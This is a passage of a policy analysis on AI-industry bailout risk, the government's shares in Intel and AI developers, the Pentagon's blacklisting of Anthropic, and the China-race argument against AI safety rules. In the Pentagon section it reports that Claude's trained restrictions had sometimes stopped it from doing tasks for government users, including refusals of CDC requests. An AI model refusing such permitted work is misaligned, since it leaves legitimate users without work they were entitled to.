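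Few private buyers would have cash at such a moment. Ramzanali proposes that the government turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud, which would preserve the computing capacity without rescuing the companies or their shareholders. A Federal Reserve programme to support the debt markets would be easier because it needs no new law, but it would help lenders first and developers only indirectly.

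### If a developer failed after a disaster

If a developer's model caused a cyberattack that did $500 billion of damage, and the courts held the company responsible, the claims could exceed everything it owned. A company that cannot pay for the harm it has caused is called *judgment-proof*.

Victims might want the developer punished, but they could receive more compensation if it survived and paid them from future profits. When the California utility PG&E agreed in December 2019 to settle with wildfire victims, it promised to pay half of the settlement in its own shares, so their compensation depended partly on the company's recovery. Customers who relied on the developer's models would also want it to keep operating, at least for a while.

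A buyer would want the models, computing contracts and staff without the claims against the developer, and bankruptcy courts can often arrange such a sale. The models might be worth less after a disaster, especially if nobody understood why it had happened. The government would have its own reason to intervene, because somebody would have to secure the models and pay the people guarding them. It could pay for this and still let the shareholders lose everything.

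Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September 2026 that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI companies, as Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. That leaves open who would compensate victims if a company ran out of money, and Altman has described the federal government as a likely insurer of last resort. Compensating victims would not rescue the developer, but companies that expected it might face less pressure to insure themselves or take care.

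### Is a bailout already under way?

In the AI Now Institute's *You May Already Be Bailing Out the AI Business*, West and Amba Kak, who run the institute together, argue that the government is already bailing out the industry with rule changes and public funds. Their examples include federal land for data centres, help with export deals and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, which will power Microsoft's data centres. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) also use the word "bailout" for a bill before Congress that would benefit AI companies.

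The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* defines a bailout as support given to prevent a collapse. By that definition, most of these measures are better described as subsidies than as bailouts. Nobody has shown that Microsoft would have collapsed without the reactor, and the borrower is supposed to repay the loan.

Cheaper power and faster permits may still make a later rescue more likely, because they encourage companies to build more, which leaves more debt outstanding if demand falls short. West also criticises a Labor Department proposal to open retirement accounts to private credit funds, which finance many data centres. The new money would help the funds now but would also put more workers' savings at risk in a crash. A future government would then find it harder to refuse help, even if nobody had intended that.

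### How much are the pledges worth?

The 2025 denials did not make a rescue harder or a collapse less damaging, and any president could reverse them. Sacks made one in a social media post, and other officials spoke to Bloomberg anonymously.

The Casar–Waters resolution is more specific, since it names the Federal Reserve's emergency lending and several Treasury tools. But it is nonbinding, as Luckey (2026) notes in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*, and would leave all those powers in place. It also opposes rescues of "insolvent" companies, but a company that has run out of cash may claim to be solvent because its assets are worth more than its debts, and officials who want to help have a reason to agree.

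The risk of political backlash is a stronger restraint. The Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises the executive branch, cites the analyst Nate Silver's finding that voters punished Democrats who had backed the bank bailout. AI companies are unpopular too, and a public pledge would give opponents something to quote. Still, the House rejected the bank rescue on September 29, 2008, then passed a revised version four days later, after share prices plunged, even though members knew both times that the rescue was unpopular.

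Measures that limit the damage from a developer's failure would be more useful than a pledge. Ramzanali suggests limiting circular investment and opaque debt, and separating AI developers from data-centre owners. Separation might stop losses from spreading between them, but it could also leave some developers without a rich parent company to pay their bills. Agencies could more simply reduce their own dependence on one developer by keeping another's models ready for use.

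### Do lenders expect a rescue?

Leicht argues that the prospect of a bailout helps OpenAI even if none comes, because it reassures investors and business partners. By this reasoning, Friar's remark hurt the company because it provoked the White House into denying a prospect that had been more useful when only implied. The argument is plausible, but Leicht cites no prices or statements from investors to support it.

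Most evidence from the credit markets, however, suggests that lenders and investors are not confident of a rescue. Broadcom charges Anthropic 9% interest, and a rating agency downgraded Oracle in July 2026 while Oracle was building data centres for OpenAI. West reports that more investors are protecting themselves against losses on AI by buying credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. They would have less reason to buy this protection if they were sure the government would step in. A clear sign of confidence would be a rating agency raising an AI borrower's credit rating because it expected government support, as agencies do for some banks and state-linked companies.

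Investors got one hint of official concern in November 2026. After a change of chief executive at Nvidia helped to wipe $500 billion off AI companies' value, President Trump intervened to reverse the change and Nvidia's shares soared, according to Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026). The intervention cost taxpayers nothing and concerned a profitable chip maker, so it is weak evidence of whether the state would pay a developer's debts.

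Lenders may also expect government help only if the whole sector crashes. Suppose they put a developer's chance of defaulting within a year at 10%, and think one in five defaults would happen in such a crash. Even if they were certain the government would then repay them in full, the extra interest they charge for default risk would fall by only about a fifth. The developer would still pay a high rate, and the government could still face a very large bill.

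## Government shareholdings: Intel and the proposals for OpenAI

If taxpayers may have to pay for a company's failure, a government shareholding could give them some of the gains from its success. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about a tenth of the chip maker Intel, and by the following summer President Trump was talking about shares in AI developers. A shareholding can also give the government a new reason to protect the company, depending on how it gets the shares, how many it holds and what it can do with them.

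### How the government got its Intel shares

Intel is the only US-owned company still trying to make the most advanced processors. The Taiwanese company TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona, so the government had another supplier on American soil. Intel was not about to collapse. It had $21.2 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2025, according to the rating agency Fitch, cited by CTech.

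The US government paid for its Intel shares with money it had already promised the company. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, lists $5.7 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, the act's programme for defence chips. In return, Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares at an average price of $20.47, which PYMNTS reported was about $4 below the market price.

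*‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents from a shareholder's lawsuit which suggest that Intel was under heavy pressure. Trump had called on its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over ties to China. A Commerce Department lawyer then told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and advised the company to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. The directors found the proposed terms unattractive but approved a deal two days later. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A federal court is due to hear the case on December 10, 2026.

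The government's shares give it little control over Intel. It has no board seat and must vote as the board recommends, except on a few matters, such as a proposal that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. It also holds warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for Intel and other companies, falls below 51%. At a share price of $56, the warrants would be worth about $8.7 billion, at the expense of other shareholders. They therefore discourage Intel from selling the foundry business, which was losing billions of dollars a year.

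The Commerce Department also agreed to treat most of Intel's obligations under the original grant agreement as discharged, as far as the law allowed. This part of the deal loosened oversight, because the department gave up some contractual control over Intel's projects and received shares with restricted voting rights.

Intel warned investors that Congress, the courts or a later administration could find the deal unauthorised. The company earned 76% of its 2024 revenue abroad, where governments might apply their rules on foreign subsidies to it because Washington owns part of it. It also warned that other companies might be less willing to make deals with it because its largest shareholder had such power over the laws affecting Intel.

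### How lenders reacted

Investors became more confident in Intel's debt before they knew the terms of the government's stake. CEIC's *Intel-Trump investment talks shore up chipmaker amid long-term headwinds* used credit default swap prices to show that Intel's perceived creditworthiness improved sharply after reports of a stake first appeared on August 14. MNI's *US TECHNOLOGY*, a note for bond investors, called the deal "credit positive" because it gave Intel more cash and because officials might nudge chip designers to use Intel's factories.

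Rating agencies were less positive. Fitch had downgraded Intel earlier that month, and S&P and Moody's had done so in 2024. In September, Fitch warned that the stake could cause "unintended inefficiencies" by affecting when and how much Intel and TSMC invested, according to Benzinga's *Trump Admin's Intel Stake Could Create 'Unintended Inefficiencies' In Global Chip Industry* (2025). When Intel sold bonds the following April, Treasury & Risk (2026) still described its ratings as a few steps above junk.

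This evidence does not show that lenders saw an implicit guarantee, because swap prices alone cannot distinguish a lower chance of default from a higher chance of rescue. Investors placed about $50 billion of orders for the $6.5 billion bond sale in April, but by then the government's shares had quadrupled in value, which was reason enough to lend without expecting a rescue. The later fall in Intel's share price offers a better test. If Intel's borrowing costs barely rose as its prospects worsened, lenders were probably counting on the government to rescue the company.

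Intel planned to use some of the money it raised in April to buy back part of an Irish factory it had sold. It is unknown whether Intel would have borrowed as much without the government as a shareholder, so the case provides little evidence about risk-taking.

### Did the government make $60 billion?

The value of the stake has swung widely.

| Date | Value of the stake | Gain after subtracting $8.9 billion |
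|---|---|---|
| April 24, 2026 | About $36 billion | About $27 billion |
| June 22, 2026 (record closing price) | About $61 billion | About $52 billion |
| November 6, 2026 | About $24 billion | About $15.5 billion |

*US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) gives the April figures, and *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) gives the June and November values. Trump said in July that the government had made "60 or $70 billion", and in September that it had gained about $60 billion. Even at the record price, the gain was about $8 billion less than his September figure.

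Trump also says that the government got the shares for nothing. There is a case for this, because the government had already promised Intel the grants. But if so, the government's gain is the value of the shares, which reached $61 billion in June and had fallen by $37 billion by early November.

All these values include 158.7 million shares that Intel placed in escrow, to be released as the Secure Enclave payments arrive, as Intel (2025) reported when the deal closed. The gains are also unrealized. Trump has suggested selling the shares slowly, according to Malay Mail (2026). The contract barred any sale for the first year and now allows sales only through offerings that banks distribute among many investors.

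### The proposals for AI developers

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI developers and companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to US households. Two months later, news outlets reported that the White House was considering a similar plan, in which OpenAI would donate shares. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a CNBC report that officials had been discussing the idea with Sam Altman for over a year. If so, the talks began before the November 2025 dispute over a federal backstop.

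Trump confirmed the discussions on June 5 and said that the public could become a partner of the companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reported that the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and linked Trump's remarks to growing hostility to AI among his supporters. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that week that the government take 50% of developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump said that his and Sanders's economic views were in some ways not "that far apart". Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, pointed out that the legal mechanism for either plan was unclear.

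In July OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5% stake, worth $42.5 billion at a valuation of $850 billion. Anthropic and the administration both denied having discussed a government stake in Anthropic, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) contrasted the company's position with OpenAI's.

In an interview with TIME magazine on September 28, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading AI developers. Asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Neither the government nor any developer appears to have announced a deal since.

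The administration has moved faster where it could exchange grants for shares. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give IBM, the chip maker GlobalFoundries and seven other companies about $2 billion for work on quantum computing, in return for shares. AI developers have no comparable unpaid grants. To get a stake in an AI developer, the government would need a donation of shares, money from Congress, or something else the company wanted.

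### How much would the public gain?

A government stake partly addresses the complaint that the public shares only in a company's losses, but the sums per household are modest. The United States has roughly 130 million households, so a 5% stake in OpenAI at that valuation would be worth about $330 per household. If a fund paid out 4% of its value a year, each household would get about $13, or about $130 with a 50% stake. OpenAI is using up cash and unlikely to pay dividends soon, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay households anything.

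A stake is also a poor way to save for a rescue, because the shares would be worth least when the company or the whole sector was in trouble. To cover later losses with the gains, the government would have to sell some shares while prices were high, and it may not want to sell an investment that is doing well.

### Owning a company and regulating it

Abdullahi (2026) noted in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* that OpenAI's reported offer raised questions about regulatory conflicts. Intel already provides an example. The Commerce Department holds the government's Intel shares and also decides which advanced chips American companies may export. If it refuses Intel a licence, it may reduce the value of its own investment.

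Suppose a new safety rule would lower OpenAI's value by 10%, or $85 billion. A government with a 5% stake would lose $4.25 billion, and one with a 50% stake would lose $42.5 billion. If the rule prevented a serious accident, either loss could be worth bearing. But the loss would show up in the share price immediately, while people might never know that the rule had prevented an accident.

The government already has a financial interest in every profitable company because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. If that does not stop it from regulating, another 5% may not add much to the conflict of interest. But a stake in one company would affect competition differently from a tax on all of them. When a customer leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, the government can tax the profit at either company. If it owned shares only in OpenAI, it would lose from the switch and have a reason to favour OpenAI when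 awarding contracts or writing rules.

The political interest may be stronger than the financial one. Discussing the Intel stake with Fortune magazine, Trump asked, "Do I get credit for it?" A president who has boasted about an investment will not want its price to collapse, even if the sum is small relative to the federal budget.

Government ownership could also help oversight. With a large voting stake, the government could press a company to adopt safety measures that no law yet requires, and a board seat would give officials information they might otherwise struggle to get. But the Intel deal gave the government no board seat and did not let it vote freely on most matters.

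It would be hard to prove that a stake had made a government lenient. Trump told TIME (2026) that regulation can put AI companies out of business when the government had no announced stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, though in the same interview he also threatened developers with penalties if their AI agents broke into government websites. If officials later bought shares and opposed a safety law, they might be continuing an existing policy.

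### Which shares would make a rescue more likely?

Lenders have to be paid before shareholders get anything, so a government that wants to save its shares in a failing company must usually make sure the lenders are paid, and lenders know this. Whether a government would want to save its shares depends on how much of the company it owns.

Suppose a rescue would cost $20 billion and raise the value of the company's shares from zero to $100 billion. A government with 5% would recover $5 billion, so its shares would not justify the expense. With 50%, it would recover $50 billion, more than the rescue cost, even without counting any benefit to the wider economy. Sanders's proposal would therefore give the government a much stronger financial reason to rescue a developer than OpenAI's offer would.

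When a government *buys shares* that a company has newly issued, the company also receives cash, as Japan's chip start-up Rapidus did. The cash makes failure less likely, but the purchase puts public money at risk. Officials who defended the purchase may later prefer to put in more money rather than admit a loss.

*Donated shares* cost taxpayers nothing if they become worthless, so the government has less reason to protect the company. But the company may expect something in return. A donation could come to look like payment for an unwritten promise of rescue, and lenders might believe in that promise even if officials did not. Regular payments to households would add to the pressure for a rescue, because a collapse would then cut the income of millions of voters.

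Shares taken in a rescue are different because the government demands them once the company is in trouble. In 2008 the US government took almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for an emergency loan. Owners who expect such terms have less to gain from a rescue, though they still benefit from cheaper borrowing before one. Announcing the terms in advance could strengthen an implicit guarantee, since a rescue that punishes shareholders is easier to defend to voters.

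Voting rights also matter, because non-voting shares make it easier for the government to say that it is not responsible for the company's decisions, and so to let the company fail. With voting shares, the government could restrain risky spending, but the public would blame it more if the company failed anyway. The Intel terms are awkward because the government would lose money if Intel took a risk and failed, but it has agreed to vote with the board that would approve that risk.

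A fund holding shares in many companies would have little reason to save any one of them, especially if rivals took over the failed company's customers. But it would lose heavily if the whole sector fell, which is when Washington would find it hardest to refuse help. OpenAI's proposed fund could therefore weaken the case for rescuing OpenAI alone but strengthen the case for rescuing the industry. A rule against putting new public money into the fund would reduce the risk of an industry-wide bailout.

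## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can depend on an AI developer without owning a stake in it. By early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models for about two years and wanted to use them more widely. When Anthropic refused a contract term, officials tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and every military contractor. If dependence made a developer hard to restrain, they should have given way instead.

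### How far the military had come to use Claude

The department began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security work. Officials gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 they awarded it a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into work across the department. The department also relied on Claude indirectly, because military contractors built it into their own products.

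The $200 million mattered little to Anthropic because it was about one day's sales at the company's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026.

The department also had other suppliers. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

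The military's terms for using Claude were already looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can pick and attack targets without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered language similar to "all lawful uses" into every contract for AI services.

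Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would rule out little. The Pentagon said it wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor autonomous weapons without human involvement, Fox News reported. The dispute was therefore mostly about who should decide how the military could use Claude.

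The department has a good case on that point. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the public, and that a vendor able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic’s Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* uses the term "reverse regulation" for private firms setting the terms on which public bodies may use a technology. The article notes that such restrictions are legal and common, but objects to firms using their leverage to settle basic questions of privacy and national security.

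Emil Michael, the official who negotiated for the department, gave a more specific reason for concern. He said Anthropic's leaders stated in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. These concerns are a reason to find another supplier, but less clearly a reason to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

### Threats and bans

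On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work. Hegseth said the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Lin thought these threats were inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger. They are easier to reconcile if officials saw the product as essential but its maker as unreliable, since a supplier that might withhold a product is a greater risk to a military that depends on it.

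Amodei publicly refused on February 26. President Trump and Hegseth announced their bans on social media the next day, and on March 3 Hegseth signed a formal determination under two laws.

| Measure | What it forbade | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Any use of Anthropic's technology by federal agencies, with six months for the Pentagon and similar users to phase it out | Lin blocked it |
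| Hegseth's order | Any business between Anthropic and companies that supply the military, even if unrelated to military work | Lin blocked it, and the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
| Designation under Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Lin found it unlawful |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Use of Claude in the department's information systems, by the department or its contractors | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

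Several civilian agencies cut off Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. A March 5 memo gave military units longer, allowing 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems. That deadline matched the six months Hegseth had already announced, so it may reflect his order more than an engineer's estimate, but it suggests that the department could not switch immediately.

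The main threat to Anthropic was losing business from its other customers. More than a hundred companies contacted it in alarm, and one partner moved a Food and Drug Administration contract to a rival's model. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of the Pentagon contract.

Lin suspended the first three measures on March 26. Challenges under the 2018 act go instead to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, which declined on April 8 to suspend the fourth measure. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in the military's AI supply during a war, according to MeriTalk. From then on, contractors could use Claude, but not on defence contracts.

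### Why the two courts disagreed

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering covert acts such as hacking, and held that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

The facts behind the designation also looked weak. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. But Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and that the department tests each new model first. Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. They conceded that the technology itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

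Lin also found procedural faults. Hegseth had not explained why milder measures would fail. The department's rules require the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. In it, he attributed the growing risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic, which violated the First Amendment. She left the department free to buy AI from another supplier.

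On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It applied the broader definition in the 2018 act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this requires no bad motive. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that opposes the ruling, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to grant it. On that reading, a supplier that builds limits into its product can be a supply chain risk even if it announces them openly.

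The majority also relied on evidence that Claude might not do what the military asked. Anthropic trains Claude with restrictions that had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

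Lin had taken a different view of similar incidents. When Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the case of the overseas operation, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor a question, but Amodei told the department before the bans that the company had no objection. The two disputed limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them on the military's systems.

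At a hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a fair worry about any large AI model, so it cannot explain why the department excluded only Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal to accept the department's terms can explain the exclusion.

The courts also disagreed about free speech, which the wording of the laws does not explain. Katsas's argument, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces at length, relies on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the department gave it a contract anyway. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when the company finally refused their terms.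 Lin gave more weight to what officials said about Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology. The order of events cannot show whether officials were reacting to the refusal or to the company's speech, because Amodei's final refusal was also a public criticism of the government. Lin also had to explain a ban that covered agencies with no military role and a boycott by private companies, neither of which was before the D.C. Circuit.

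Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the 2018 act at deceptive acts by "nefarious actors", not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable becomes a risk. She did not decide the free speech claim because she would have struck down the designation without it.

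On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that the September ruling may not last.

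### Officials kept dealing with Anthropic

On March 4, a day after the designations, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin took the email as evidence that the security concerns were a pretext. It also fits the D.C. Circuit majority's view that officials mainly wanted a contract term and would have ended the dispute if they had got it.

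The government's interest grew in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. NASA had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services weeks earlier.

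Lin's injunction had lifted the government-wide ban by then, so NASA was free to return. The National Security Agency's reported adoption is harder to explain, because the agency belongs to the Defense Department, where the other designation was still in force, and it is unclear whether it had an exemption. If the reports were right, part of the department was adopting Anthropic's newest model while the department's lawyers defended excluding the company. That suggests a ban is harder to maintain when a supplier has something its rivals cannot yet match.

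### Who had the leverage?

A supplier gains leverage from a customer's dependence only if the supplier can withhold something. Anthropic could not switch off the models the military already had, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic could still withhold future models, and replacing the current ones would take the Pentagon time and money. But the government could threaten Anthropic's sales to thousands of other businesses, and could expect judges to defer to it on national security.

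Rival suppliers made the threat easier to carry out. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Nextgov, and the Pentagon planned to add more models to it. The department could expand its use of AI without accepting Anthropic's terms, although the number of users does not prove that other models could replace Claude in classified work.

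A developer with no rivals would have had more bargaining power but would not necessarily have been safer. Banning it would have hurt the military more, so officials would have had more reason to carry out their other threat and compel the company to work for them.

The dispute should worry anyone who lends to Anthropic because they believe its strategic importance guarantees a rescue. The administration was willing to cost the company billions of dollars over a contract term. Even using the Defense Production Act, as the administration threatened to do, would have secured only the models.

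The case is much weaker evidence about whether the government would restrain a developer for safety reasons. Anthropic had not broken a safety rule. Officials punished it for refusing to lift a limit on how they could use its product, and they stood to gain more freedom if it gave in. A safety rule could delay a model that the military wanted, so an administration that is harsh in a contract dispute might still be reluctant to regulate. The fate of federal AI safety legislation is a better test of the government's willingness to do so.

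Lawfare, a website on national security law, pointed out while the case was before Lin that the department could instead have ended its contracts, declined to renew them and told particular contractors not to use Claude. By going further, the department gave other developers a reason to avoid setting similar limits. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage experts from openly debating how AI could be misused.

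## The race with China as a reason not to regulate AI developers

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law setting safety requirements for frontier AI developers. Opponents of such laws often argue that the United States should not pass them because it is in a race with China. If this argument is why Congress has not acted, developers' strategic importance protects them from regulation even though the government has not promised them money.

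The race with China probably explains less of the opposition to AI regulation than its place in political speeches suggests. The Trump administration had other reasons to oppose regulation. When a new model alarmed officials in 2026, they used national security also to justify a control stricter than any state's AI safety law.

### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises:

1. The United States and China are racing to develop the most capable AI.
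2. Safety rules would noticeably slow American developers.
3. The delay could cost the United States its lead.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harms the rules would prevent.

The conclusion needs all four. Someone can believe that the race is real and still support a rule that costs little time.

The first premise is broadly right, although the two governments may not be competing for the same thing. American officials talk mostly about having the best models. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through industry and public services, though Chinese developers such as DeepSeek also want to build the most capable models. Safety rules for frontier developers would have little effect on how quickly factories and hospitals adopt AI.

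### Would safety rules slow American developers?

The frontier safety laws that states have passed require little that developers were not already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills failed and that those that passed mirrored industry practice. Bullock (2026) observes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with California's law by publishing a short, general account of how it manages risk.

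California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical transparency requirements, so a developer can meet them with much the same documents. Supporters of federal preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, complain of a costly patchwork of rules. That complaint is probably fairer for laws on other subjects, such as children's chatbots and automated decisions.

A federal law could cost developers more. A House draft would apply its main safety duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and fine them up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A company fined the maximum every day for a year would owe $365 million, or about two days of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Fines of that size would not ruin a leading developer and might not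 deter one.

Testing before release would delay models as well as cost money. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government access to a model for 30 days before releasing it, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The added delay may be shorter than the access period if developers do their own testing at the same time. A power to block a model could cause a much longer delay, because a block might have no fixed end.

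### How much delay could the lead absorb?

The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The best Chinese models were still some months behind at the end of that year. These comparisons rely on released models, and leading American developers have stronger unreleased ones, so the true gap may be larger.

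If every American model came out 30 days late, a seven-month lead would shrink by a month and then stay the same. The lead would keep shrinking if rules slowed research itself.

| Effect of the rules | Lead after one year | Lead after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Every release comes 30 days later | 6 months | 6 months |
| Every release comes 90 days later | 4 months | 4 months |
| Research is 5% slower | 6.4 months | 5.2 months |
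| Research is 20% slower | 4.6 months | None |

These figures assume that Chinese developers will keep up their present pace whatever American companies do. That may be too pessimistic. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of training models on the outputs of American ones, and if they are right, delaying an American release would also delay the Chinese models trained on it.

The table could also be too optimistic. If AI systems take over most AI research, a lead of a few months might grow into a very large one, and each month of delay would matter more. This is the strongest argument for the third premise. But faster research would also make an unsafe model more dangerous and leave less time to notice the problem, so it strengthens the case for testing too.

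China also regulates its AI companies, although opponents of regulation often assume that it would burden only American ones. Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering many generative AI services to the public, and hundreds of services have registered. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

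Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier under these rules, so requiring approval before release does not necessarily put a country out of the race. In 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, named the American ban on advanced chips as the company's main problem. The comparison is limited because much of the Chinese assessment concerns political content, and Chinese companies might have been closer to the frontier without it. The rules also give little assurance that China would match American requirements on biological weapons or loss of control.

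### Would losing the lead be worse than the risks?

The fourth premise compares two harms, and the answer depends on how much a rule changes the chance of each. Suppose a testing rule lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 percentage point and raises the chance that China takes the lead by 5 points. The rule is worth having if the catastrophe would be more than five times as bad as losing the lead. If the rule raises China's chance by only half a point, the catastrophe only has to be more than half as bad as losing the lead.

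Nobody has reliable numbers for these chances, and "losing the lead" could mean that a Chinese company has the best model for one summer or that China gains a lasting military advantage. People who cite the race to oppose a modest rule usually have the military advantage in mind, but a 30-day delay is much more likely to cause the brief lead. Winning also does not remove the risks, because an American model that helped someone make a biological weapon would endanger Americans even if China were years behind.

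### US policy in 2025

Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's position at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, saying that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He also suspected that big companies might ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors, an objection unrelated to China.

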